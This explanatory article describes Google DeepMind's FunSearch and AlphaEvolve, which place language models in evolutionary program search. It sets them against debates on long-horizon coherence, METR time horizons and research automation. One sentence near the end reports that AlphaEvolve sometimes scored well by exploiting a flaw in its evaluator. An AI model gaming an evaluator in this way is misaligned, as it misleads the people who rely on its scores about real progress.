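# Evolutionary search systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve as an alternative to long-horizon coherence

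## Long-horizon coherence and why research seems to need it

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are Google DeepMind systems that look for new algorithms and mathematical objects by placing a large language model inside a search. The model writes a short program, another program runs and scores it, and the programs with good scores go back to the model as material for the next attempt. This cycle repeats many times. No single attempt has to stay on track for long, and the model keeps no memory of its own between attempts. This seems at odds with the view of several prominent forecasters of AI progress that research needs a machine that can keep working on one problem for weeks or months.

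An example shows where that expectation comes from. Suppose a company holds a large dataset in one cloud region and wants to copy it to many others as cheaply as possible within a time limit. Links between regions differ in price, and the data can pass through intermediate regions to avoid the expensive ones. An engineer must first decide what kind of problem this is. It looks like the Steiner tree problem, a textbook task of finding the cheapest tree that connects a set of points. It can also be written as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, and general-purpose solvers exist for these. The engineer picks one approach, writes the code, measures the cost and finds it disappointing. The engineer must then judge whether the idea is bad or only this first version of it. That judgment depends on what the engineer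 tried earlier and why, and it determines what happens in the following weeks. A project of several months is a long series of such decisions, and much of its value by the end lies in knowing which approaches failed and why.

Language models do not work like this by default. A model call is one request to a model and its reply. The context window is the text the model can take into account in one call: the instructions, any documents, and any record of earlier work that someone has included. For longer work, developers build a coding agent, a language model that plans, runs code and uses tools over many steps, with the result of each step added to the text for the next call. Long-horizon coherence is the ability to pursue one goal over a long piece of work in this way, remembering what was tried and why, without drifting or letting errors accumulate.

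Continual learning is a different ability from long-horizon coherence, though people often mention the two together. It means lasting improvement from experience after a model's training ends. An ordinary call doesn't change the model's weights, so a lesson from Monday's work affects Tuesday's only if it appears in Tuesday's input. A model could in principle stay coherent through a month-long project and be no better at the next one.

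### How long runs go wrong

The most obvious danger is an error that later work builds on. If the engineer's measuring script leaves out a fee, every later comparison contains the same mistake, and an agent that finds its own earlier conclusions in the context has no obvious reason to reopen them. Even a small chance of error at each step can make an error likely over hundreds of steps. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which evaluated seven leading models on 36 long tasks in AI research and development, found that when agents reused what they had learned earlier, either in the same task or in another one, it sometimes improved their later decisions and sometimes misled them.

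Agents also lose track of their reasoning over long runs. As an agent works, its record of experiments, logs and false starts fills the context window, and eventually it has to stop or discard something. *Enabling Long-Horizon Systems Research*, a post from MIT's computer science laboratory, describes this problem in Glia, an agent that designs computer systems by running experiments. Well before the window was full, Glia's reasoning got worse and it forgot why it had tried things. The post calls this limit the "coherence ceiling". Code and scores are easy to save to disk, but the reasoning that connects them is harder to preserve.

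The same post describes a run on the data-copying problem in which a record of the reasons for an approach kept it from being abandoned. The run began with a good tree-based method that had a cost of $772. An agent then tried an integer-program approach, which raised the cost to $1,104, and the next attempt at it failed outright. The scores alone gave no reason to continue. But the system, Engram, passes written notes from each agent to the next. A fresh agent read why the approach had seemed promising, reduced the number of links to consider, and reached $644. The published solution by human experts, which also treats the problem as an integer program, costs $626.

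Another concern is anchoring on early ideas. Over ten runs on this problem, Glia's average best cost was $706, and three evolutionary systems, including FunSearch, averaged between $719 and $782. All of them stayed close to the tree-based framing they had started with. Reaching the better framing required passing through versions that scored worse, which a search that rewards only the score tends to discard. So short calls do not by themselves prevent anchoring. The comparison covers only one problem and comes from Engram's own developers, so the size of the gap is less trustworthy than the mechanism.

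These limits may have loosened. In Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), early users of that OpenAI model reported that it stayed coherent over billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in a single agent thread. They had used more than 20 billion tokens on practical jobs such as training models, repairing deployed systems and supervising other agents. These users were enthusiastic and did not measure coherence, but their reports are some evidence that the limit Glia hit is not a permanent feature of language models.

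### Why forecasters treat coherence as a requirement

In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimates at least a 60% chance that AI research and development with no human involvement will arrive by the end of 2028. Part of his argument is that much of an AI researcher's work breaks down into tasks of a few hours, such as cleaning data or launching experiments, and models can already do tasks of that length. As models become able to work for longer, they can chain more of these tasks into complex sequences. On this view, delegating work to a model requires it to be skilled and able to work alone for a long time without human correction.

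The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put a number on the requirement. Its milestone is the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) tied this milestone to the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo cut his median estimate of the necessary length from three years of human work to one year, because a new model had impressed him.

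A cut that large suggests that nobody knows the right number. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, called it unclear which task length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive during 2027. The largest influence on that forecast was an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress, and task length had become one indicator among several. Forecasters seem to agree that long independent work matters, but to have no settled view of how much of it automated research would take.

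The case for continual learning is based on how much people learn by working on a project. After six months, someone knows the code, the dead ends and the habits of colleagues, and little of that is written down. A model that starts every session from the same state remains a newcomer unless its notes are good enough to make up for this missing knowledge. Whether notes can do that is partly an empirical question, and the mixed results in *Beyond Final Scores* suggest that keeping a record is easier than using it well.

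### Measuring the length of a task

The standard measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed with a given probability. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates. It then runs the model on each task several times and fits a logistic curve, which in its usual form is

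P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where t is the human time for a task, P(t) is the model's chance of success, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. Solving for a chance of 80% gives t = h × 4^(−1/β). With β = 1, for instance, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of only 10.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, not how long the model works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people used for comparison have little background in the project, so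 they are closer to new hires than to the experienced worker described above.

Clark traces the growth of the 50% horizon from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that in January she predicted a best horizon of about 24 hours at the end of the year, but by March she thought this much too conservative. She also warned against taking the 12 hours literally, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had too few very long tasks left to tell strong models apart, and in May METR marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

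METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the latest figure for recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, is about one human working week, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, that matches Cotra's 80th percentile for the end of the year. So models in late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

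The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's earlier analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is a greater concern for the new suite, where most human times are estimates. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly harder for models, so going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

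A bigger doubt is whether the horizon carries over to ordinary work. METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a program can check whether a model succeeded. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google released on tasks inside the companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. Some of that gap may be due to the extrapolation, but METR's own update also gives reason for doubt. It included tasks that depend on judgment, one of which required models to design new evaluations for METR. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

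### Answers that are hard to find and easy to check

Models appear to do best where a program can check the answer, and evolutionary search works only with such a check. A wedding seating plan is an everyday example of a problem with easily checked answers. Finding a good plan for 120 guests, with a dozen feuds and several people who must sit near the door, can take an evening, but you can check one in a minute by going round the tables and counting the broken rules. Someone with no talent for planning could get far by making many small changes and keeping those that lower the count.

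In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, a candidate is a program that the language model proposes, and the evaluator is another program that runs the candidate and scores it without human judgment. Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates and makes new ones by altering or combining those that scored well. The language model alters them, usually in one short call that contains a few earlier candidates and their scores.

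Evolutionary search would hardly count as long work by METR's definition. METR says that solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems in a row is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could work on the problems in parallel. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before. Evolutionary search falls somewhere between the two. Each call is short and starts afresh, but the calls are not independent, because a late candidate may descend from hundreds of earlier ones and contain what worked in them, though not the reasons it worked. This leaves the question of whether many short calls and an evaluator can do what one long effort does.

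## FunSearch: short model calls and scored programs

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, and most later systems of this kind build on its design. Other researchers had already used language models to alter code, for instance to design virtual robots that travel as far as possible over simulated ground. FunSearch was new in applying the technique to open problems in mathematics, where a high enough score is a discovery. The paper's main example is the cap set problem, which requires only arithmetic with 0, 1 and 2.

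### The cap set problem

The cap set problem is to find, for each n, the largest set of points in an n-dimensional space that contains no complete line. Such a set is called a cap set. Each point is a list of n numbers, each of which is 0, 1 or 2, so the space has 3^n points. Three different points form a line if their entries in every position add up to a multiple of 3. This happens exactly when the three entries in each position are all equal or all different.

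In two dimensions, the nine points form a three-by-three grid with 12 lines, counting diagonals that wrap around the edges. The points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set of size 4. A cap set of size 5 is impossible. No row can contain three of its points, so the rows would have to contain two, two and one. Besides its own row, three lines pass through the lone point P, and together they cover the six points of the other two rows. Four of those six are in the set, so at least two of them lie on the same line through P, and the set contains that whole line.

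The maximum size of a cap set rises to 9, 20, 45 and 112 in dimensions 3 to 6, and mathematicians had only bounds for higher dimensions. Dimension 8 has 6,561 points and about seven million lines. Zhai, Wei and colleagues (2025) estimate in *X-evolve* that there are roughly 10^779 ways to choose 512 of those points. Before FunSearch, the largest known cap set in dimension 8 had 496 points.

### One cycle of the search

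A person first writes a skeleton, the part of the program that stays fixed. For cap sets, the skeleton is a greedy algorithm. It gives every point a priority, takes the point with the highest priority, removes all points that would now complete a line, and repeats until no points remain. The evaluator counts the points taken. Only one short function, "priority", can change. It receives a point and returns a number, and its starting version returns zero for every point.

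Even that version produces a useful starting score, because the skeleton breaks ties in dictionary order. In two dimensions it takes (0,0) and (0,1), which rule out (0,2), and then (1,0) and (1,1), which rule out everything else. The result is the four-point set above. In n dimensions the same rule selects exactly the points that contain no 2, so the score is 2^n. In dimension 8 the search therefore starts from 256 and has to double it.

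FunSearch divides its archive of scored candidates among ten islands, which are populations that evolve separately. To build the prompt that starts each cycle, it picks an island at random and draws two earlier versions of the function from it. The lower-scoring version is labelled "priority_v0" and the higher-scoring one "priority_v1". The first line of "priority_v2" follows, and the model writes the body. Because the prompt contains two examples, the model can pick up a pattern common to both or combine their features. The prompt leaves out the greedy algorithm, the evaluator and the rest of the run's history.

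An evaluator then puts the new function into the skeleton and runs it. For cap sets, the limit is 30 seconds and two gigabytes of memory. FunSearch discards functions that crash, exceed the limits or give invalid output. It stores the others with their scores on the island that supplied the prompt, and can include them in later prompts.

The choice of which versions to show favours high scores. Within an island, FunSearch groups programs that have the same scores on all test inputs into clusters, and picks cluster i with probability

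P_i = e^(s_i / T) / Σ_j e^(s_j / T)

where s_i is the cluster's score and T is a "temperature". The temperature falls from 0.1 towards zero while the island collects 30,000 programs, then jumps back to 0.1. Inside a cluster, shorter programs have a better chance. If the scores are plain point counts, as in the pseudocode that Romera-Paredes and colleagues published in their supplement, a lead of one point makes a cluster about 22,000 times likelier to be picked even at the highest temperature. An island therefore works mostly on its current leaders, and much of the variety has to come from having several islands.

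Every four hours, FunSearch wipes the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. This guards against getting stuck at a local optimum, a program that no small change improves although a very different one would score higher. The reset gives a stuck island a better program to start from, while the surviving islands continue their searches.

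The standard set-up ran 15 copies of the model and 140 evaluators at the same time. The model was Codey, a coding model from Google's PaLM 2 family, and the researchers chose it for speed over quality. They report using around a million samples for the paper's results.

### Why a scoring function is easier than a list

A model that wrote out 512 points directly could spoil the whole answer with one wrong entry. Fawzi (2026), a co-author of the paper, points out in the slides *FunSearch* that the skeleton can't make that mistake because it adds only points that are still allowed, so its output is always a cap set. Even a silly function gets a usable score if it runs within the limits. A small edit to the formula can also move hundreds of points at once in a consistent way.

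In principle this can still produce the best cap set, because a function that returned 1 for the set's members and 0 for all other points would make the skeleton build exactly that set. But such a function is short only if the set has a pattern, so the approach depends on good answers having patterns. Romera-Paredes and colleagues suggest that FunSearch does well because it is biased towards objects with low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object.

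The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024) objects in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* that this can't be the explanation. He notes that about 40 lines of brute-force code would compute the true maximum for any n, though they would take far too long to run. Very short programs for the best answer therefore exist, but FunSearch doesn't find them and shouldn't. The objection seems right about the term, but the practical point still holds, because the time limit restricts the search to programs that are both short and quick.

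### The records

In dimension 8, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, 16 more than the previous best. Only four of 140 runs reached that size. In dimensions 3 to 7, it matched the best known sizes.

Mathematicians care more about how fast the maximum grows as n increases. Two cap sets combine into one whose dimension is the sum of theirs and whose size is the product, so a cap set of N points in dimension n implies a growth rate of at least N^(1/n) per dimension. The new set does not improve this bound, because 512^(1/8) is about 2.181, while the old 112-point set in dimension 6 already gives 2.196. Better bounds come from admissible sets, which specify how to combine small cap sets into very large ones. In the version FunSearch used, an admissible set consists of lists of 0s, 1s and 2s. All the lists have the same number of nonzero entries, but no two have them in exactly the same positions.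 For any three lists, some position must hold the values 0, 1, 2 or 0, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 2.

Yves Edel had used this method to prove a rate of 2.2174 in 2004, and *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (Tyrrell, 2022) raised it to 2.2180. Starting again from a function that returned zero, FunSearch found a full-size admissible set in 12 dimensions, which gave 2.2184. After a change to the skeleton, it reached 2.2202 with a set of 237,984 lists in 24 dimensions that a few lines of code can generate. The best proven upper bound was 2.756, so most of the gap remained.

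Conventional software did worse on the same task. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran 1,024 copies of a standard constraint solver for at least 50 hours each. The solver succeeded in 9 dimensions but failed in 10, and it reached 11 when given hand-made hints.

Finding a full-size set in 15 dimensions took about two million programs. The researchers estimated that repeating such an experiment would take two days on rented machines and cost $800 to $1,400. Davis obtained figures for the best run from one of the paper's authors. The starting function fell 1,161 short of the full 3,003 lists. The gap narrowed to 468 after 840 calls and to 75 after 88,548, and it closed after 1,732,100. Early progress was fast, but the record depended on the last 75 lists, which took about 95% of the calls, and most of those attempts failed.

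### What the mathematicians learned from the code

The program that built the 512-point set also helped the researchers understand its structure. They looked at the points in the order in which the program had added them. The first 128 had no zeros, the next 256 had exactly four nonzero entries, and the last 128 had five. A cap set has no inherent order, so a bare list of points could easily have scattered these groups. There are 256 points without zeros in dimension 8, and the set contained exactly half of them. The researchers found a clue to which half in the code, which compared entries in three pairs of mirrored positions. Of the points without zeros, the set contained those in which at least two of the three pairs match. After more work, the team could describe the whole set by explicit rules, which resembled the known construction of the 112-point set in dimension 6.

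The program for the 12-dimensional admissible set revealed a symmetry. It used each position's number only through its remainder when divided by 4, which sorts the 12 positions into four groups of three. Rotating the entries within a group left the priority unchanged. To see the pattern better, the researchers had FunSearch evolve the function again with a tiny penalty for every high-priority list that the skeleton had to skip. They then checked that the admissible set itself had the symmetry, and rewrote the skeleton to search only symmetric sets. This much smaller space made 15, 21 and 24 dimensions feasible to search.

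Fewer than 1% of the full-size sets in 12 dimensions have this symmetry, yet all three runs that found a full-size set found a symmetric one. Code that treats positions alike is shorter and looks more like code people write, so the selection rule and the model probably both favored it.

The search as first set up contributed 0.0004 of the 0.0022 total improvement in the growth rate. The other 0.0018 came after researchers had read the code, formed a hypothesis and changed what the system was looking for. The archive served as memory within a run, but long-horizon coherence across runs depended on the researchers, who remembered what had happened and decided what it meant.

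### Bin packing

Online bin packing is a more practical test. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next one appears. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. A common rule, best fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room. The skeleton puts each item into the bin with the highest score. FunSearch started with best fit and evolved the function that scores the bins.

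On a standard benchmark with 1,000 items, best fit used 4.94% more bins than a theoretical minimum. The evolved rule used 2.47% more, although its training instances had only 120 items each. On 100,000 items drawn from a Weibull distribution, which is commonly used to model job scheduling, the excess was 3.79% for best fit and 0.03% for the evolved rule. All ten runs on the Weibull data beat best fit, so beating it was far easier than reaching the cap set record.

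The evolved rules are easy to understand. They put an item into a nearly full bin only when the fit is very tight, and otherwise choose a bin with more room to spare. In the standard benchmark no item is smaller than 20, so a gap of 18 or 19 can never be filled, and best fit leaves many such gaps. Davis could not tell whether best fit was still the strongest known method, so FunSearch's margin over it may overstate the improvement on earlier methods.

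### Davis's criticism

In *FunSearch*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the work, Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) wrote that they would extend it to "society's pressing scientific and engineering challenges". Davis saw essentially no reason to believe this, and called the approach one of the "most niche and least promising" ways of applying AI to mathematics. FunSearch needs a problem with a fast evaluator, a graded score and a skeleton with one small piece missing, and Davis thought few problems would qualify. The paper also did not say which other problems the team had tried, so readers could not judge how often the method fails.

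Davis also found the model's part in the work remarkably shallow. It repeatedly receives two functions and writes a third, without being told what they are for. Davis argued that a superhuman mathematician's ability would go unused in the same role, because nobody would mention the problem. Davis gave 99.99% of the credit for the symmetry to Jordan Ellenberg, the mathematician on the team, who had helped to prove the upper bound of 2.756.

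The point about the prompt is slightly overstated, since the published skeleton includes a one-line description of the function that mentions a cap set. But Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that the model made little use of context and served mainly as a source of varied, working programs with an occasional good idea. The better reply is that the shallow calls make the result more interesting if the aim is to learn how much sustained reasoning a discovery requires. A fast model from 2023, writing a few lines at a time with no plan, helped produce a cap set that specialists had not found, and anyone can check its 512 points. Davis is right, though, that the calls reveal little about the model's grasp of mathematics.

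Davis's forecast has held up less well. FunSearch did have successors. The best known, AlphaEvolve, can rewrite whole programs rather than just one function. By June 2026 Fawzi was reporting that AlphaEvolve had helped advance hundreds of mathematical problems and that people were applying the approach very widely. Fawzi is hardly neutral, but a dead end would not have attracted so much follow-up work.

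Later systems also describe the problem to the model. X-evolve (Zhai et al.) does this and asks for programs with adjustable parts, so that an ordinary search can try many settings of each program. It found a 512-point cap set in three of five runs, and typically needed fewer than 20,000 model calls to get good results. Its success rate is not directly comparable with FunSearch's four in 140, because each model call yields many candidates and its cap set prompt included an instruction to look at mirrored positions, the feature that stood out in FunSearch's program. In X-evolve's tests on a related problem, larger models did no better than smaller ones, which suggests that mathematical knowledge still played only a small part.

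### Later records

FunSearch's model and its growth-rate record are both out of date. X-evolve raised the lower bound slightly, to 2.2203, with an admissible set in 27 dimensions. Eric Naslund announced a bound of 2.22175 in September 2026, and two months later Lu (2026) proved 2.2292 in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*.

| Year | Source | Lower bound on the growth rate |
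|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Edel | 2.2174 |
| 2022 | Tyrrell | 2.2180 |
| 2023 | Romera-Paredes and colleagues | 2.2202 |
| 2025 | Zhai and colleagues | 2.2203 |
| September 2026 | Naslund | 2.22175 |
| November 2026 | Lu | 2.2292 |

The last step is more than three times the size of FunSearch's total improvement, and it came from a new theoretical construction rather than a larger admissible set. Some of the most striking AI results of 2026 in other areas of mathematics also came from long reasoning. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes how a general reasoning model beat a record Paul Erdős set eight decades ago, after producing hundreds of pages of logic and calculation. These results give some support to Davis's low ranking of FunSearch.

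Lu's proof still depends on the 512-point cap set that FunSearch found. It deletes one coordinate from every point and keeps the 160 resulting points that come from two different points in the original set. It then uses these 160 points to build the seven-dimensional blocks of the new construction.

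## AlphaEvolve: how it works and what it found

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. Like FunSearch, it needs a graded score, but it works with a much wider range of programs and evaluators. It can change whole files of code and spend hours testing a single candidate. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes the system and reports results in mathematics, algorithm design and the running of Google's computers.

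### What changed since FunSearch

A user starts with a complete program and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The marked parts can span several functions and hundreds of lines, whereas FunSearch evolved one function of at most 20 lines. The starting program can be crude as long as it runs. The user also writes the evaluator, which may return several scores.

In each cycle, the search loop picks one program from the archive to improve and a few others as inspiration. The prompt contains their code and scores, along with any user-supplied background, such as equations or a research paper. The background addresses one of Davis's complaints about FunSearch, that nobody told the model what its functions were for. The model replies with search-and-replace blocks, each of which quotes a passage of the current program and gives its replacement. Changing three lines of a 300-line file therefore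 takes only a few lines of output and leaves the rest intact. For very short programs, the prompt can request a complete rewrite instead.

Novikov and colleagues illustrate this with a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt shows an earlier version with an accuracy of 79.6% and the current version with 86.2%. In the sample reply, the model argues that the current network is too simple, then adds layers and changes the training method to guard against overfitting. The whole argument fits in one call, and later calls receive mainly the edited program and its scores.

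AlphaEvolve used two Google models from early 2025. Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast, which allowed many attempts, while the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally produced better ideas. FunSearch had used a small model and gained nothing from a larger one.

AlphaEvolve evaluates each new candidate in stages. It starts with small, easy tests, and only candidates that do well go on to harder ones that need more computing. Because this removes weak candidates early, AlphaEvolve can spend around 100 hours of computing on a promising one, spread over many machines, whereas FunSearch needed an evaluator that finished within 20 minutes on one processor. Users can also ask for several scores at once, which often helps even if they care about only one of them. Novikov and colleagues suggest that programs that excel on different scores tend to work differently, so the prompts contain more varied examples.

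The archive combines islands, as in FunSearch, with an idea from MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate of each kind instead of only the best overall. A standard MAP-Elites archive might sort programs by length and running time. A new program competes only with others of similar length and speed, so an unusual program with a mediocre score can survive long enough for later edits to improve it. Novikov and colleagues give few details of how AlphaEvolve combines the two methods.

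With these changes, AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of model samples where FunSearch needed millions. This is probably partly because each sample can now set off much more work, as in the system's best-known result.

### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

The textbook way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Two of his seven products are

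p = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and q = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

and their sum is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, which is the top-right entry of the answer. That entry also takes two multiplications in the textbook method, so there is no saving yet. But Strassen's method uses p again in the bottom-right entry and q again in the top-left one, and through this kind of sharing seven products are enough for all four entries.

The method also works when the entries are themselves matrices. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so seven block products with seven multiplications each give 49, compared with 64 in the textbook method. A scheme's rank is the number of scalar multiplications it uses. Applying a rank-R scheme for 4×4 matrices recursively to blocks multiplies n×n matrices in roughly n^(log₄ R) steps. That is n^2.807 for rank 49 and n^2.792 for rank 48, so removing one multiplication makes a bigger difference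 as the matrices get larger.

To find a scheme, one has to solve a large set of equations. Each of the R products multiplies a weighted sum of entries of the first matrix by a weighted sum of entries of the second, and further weights determine how much the product adds to each entry of the result. The weights must satisfy

Σᵣ uᵣ(i) vᵣ(j) wᵣ(k) = T(i, j, k)

for all i, j and k, where r runs from 1 to R. T(i, j, k) is 1 if the i-th entry of the first matrix times the j-th entry of the second belongs in the k-th entry of the result, and 0 otherwise. For 4×4 matrices there are 16 choices for each of i, j and k, which makes 4,096 equations. A scheme of rank 48 is a table of 2,304 numbers that solves them all.

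AlphaEvolve used its models to edit a program that searches for this table, rather than to produce the table directly. The initial program was a standard numerical method that starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error in the equations. The evaluator ran each version from many random starting points on a range of matrix sizes, and recorded the lowest rank it reached and the share of starting points that reached it. Rank changes only in whole steps, but a version that reaches rank 49 more often than its parent gets a better score, so the search can make progress before any version reaches 48. The evaluator also rounded the weights to whole or half numbers, so that a successful scheme was exact.

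The version that found the 48-multiplication scheme was 15 mutations away from the initial program. These mutations changed how the procedure picks its starting weights, updates them and measures error. One added random noise that fades during the run. Another added a growing penalty for weights far from a whole or half number, which makes the final rounding safer. An engineer might spend weeks on a series of improvements like this. AlphaEvolve stored its progress between model calls in the program and used the evaluator's scores to select which changes to keep.

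Novikov and colleagues present the result as the first improvement on Strassen's 49 in this setting after 56 years. AlphaEvolve's scheme uses complex numbers. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, reached 47 multiplications in 2022, but only for arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed for ordinary numbers, but they fail when the entries are blocks, so they don't help with larger matrices. In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) mention in a footnote that someone had announced a similar result earlier.

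Dumas and colleagues then removed the need for complex numbers. They started from the identity AB = (AV)(V⁻¹B), which holds for any invertible matrix V. Substitutions of this kind change a scheme's weights but not its number of multiplications. They found one that turned AlphaEvolve's scheme into a scheme with only rational weights, which works in any number system where division by 2 is possible.

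AlphaEvolve tried 54 combinations of matrix sizes. It matched the best known rank in 38 cases, beat it in 14 and fell short in two, both among the larger sizes. For 6×6 matrices it needed 156 multiplications, where a method using 153 was already known. The evolved programs often ran out of memory on sizes beyond 5×5. For some sizes the researchers got better results by putting their own ideas into the initial program, though the search that found the 48-multiplication scheme started from a simple program.

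In some cases where AlphaEvolve only matched the best known result, there may have been little room to improve. For 3×3 matrices it matched the 23 multiplications known since 1976, and *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) has since proved that no scheme modulo 2 can use fewer. The proof also rules out a 22-multiplication scheme with whole-number weights, because such a scheme would work modulo 2, but a scheme with fractional weights could still use fewer than 23.

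### The first survey: more than 50 problems

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems in analysis, combinatorics, number theory and geometry. It matched the best known construction for about 75% of them and found a better one for about 20%. Each run started from a simple or random construction.

In one improvement, AlphaEvolve packed 12 regular hexagons with sides of length 1 into a larger hexagon with sides of length 3.942, down from 4. A more famous improvement concerned the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions it is 12. In 11 dimensions the best known arrangement had 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593.

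This result is easy to check. AlphaEvolve produced 593 points with whole-number coordinates. The distance between any two points is greater than the distance from any point to the origin. In a triangle formed by the origin and two of the points, the side between the points is therefore the longest, so the angle at the origin is the largest and must be at least 60 degrees. Spheres placed in those directions can't overlap. Because the coordinates are whole numbers, a short program can check every pair without rounding errors.

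### The second survey: 67 problems

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports AlphaEvolve's successes and failures on 67 problems. The team included the mathematician Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner of Google DeepMind. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several.

For most problems the team used what they call search mode, in which each candidate is a program that has a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far. A model call is slow and uses a lot of compute, but the program it produces may try millions of constructions with little compute. Programs that make large changes tend to do well early on, and programs that fine-tune take over later, so several programs in turn often contribute to the final construction. Counting model calls therefore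 leaves out most of the search, which probably explains part of the drop from millions of samples to thousands. The best construction also serves as a second form of memory, alongside the archive of programs, because every new program starts from it.

In generalizer mode, a program has to produce a construction for every size of a problem, and the evaluator averages its scores over many sizes. The team used this mode to search for the smallest possible Kakeya sets, which are sets of points that contain a complete line in every direction. Each point is a list of numbers modulo a prime p. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a rule that works for every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. The resulting sets are slightly smaller than the previous best, though the formula for their size has the same two leading terms.

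AlphaEvolve's search found the rule but had tested it only on particular primes, and testing more could not have proved that it holds in general. Deep Think, a Google model built for long reasoning, proved that it does, and another system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into one that the proof assistant Lean could check. In four dimensions, Deep Think's argument involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand.

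### How much the experts contributed

Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average, and Georgiev and colleagues expected a conventional computer search to take much longer to prepare. But experts on a problem always got much better results than non-experts, and good advice in the prompt almost always led to a much better construction. AlphaEvolve tended to follow the general idea of the advice and get as much out of it as it could.

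An experiment with Nikodym sets shows that a small hint can be enough. For every point in the space, a Nikodym set contains all the other points on some line through that point, and again smaller is better. For certain planes with q² points, mathematicians know how to leave out about q^(3/2) points. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve left out only q log q points, up to a constant factor. For q near 10,000, that is roughly a hundred thousand points instead of a million. The researchers then repeated the run and told AlphaEvolve in the prompt what size was possible. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of q^(3/2) points, and eventually matched the known result.

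Nobody can give that hint for an open problem, because the best possible size is unknown. A system that rediscovers a known record after being told the target may do worse when there is no target. The experiment also suggests that the first run stopped more because it was not pushed further than because it could not do better, and a person who knows the field can often correct that.

People also took over when AlphaEvolve's answers were promising but hard to work with. Its first Nikodym sets in three dimensions used complicated surfaces that were hard for Deep Think to analyse. The researchers replaced these with simpler surfaces, added some ideas from probability, and obtained a better construction than any previously known. Tao developed this construction in a separate paper.

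AlphaEvolve did best when a small improvement in a program led to a small improvement in its score. When the score gave no such guidance, AlphaEvolve sometimes missed known results by a wide margin. It also sometimes scored well by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator. Because it produces examples, it can show that a bound is achievable but can't prove that nothing better exists.

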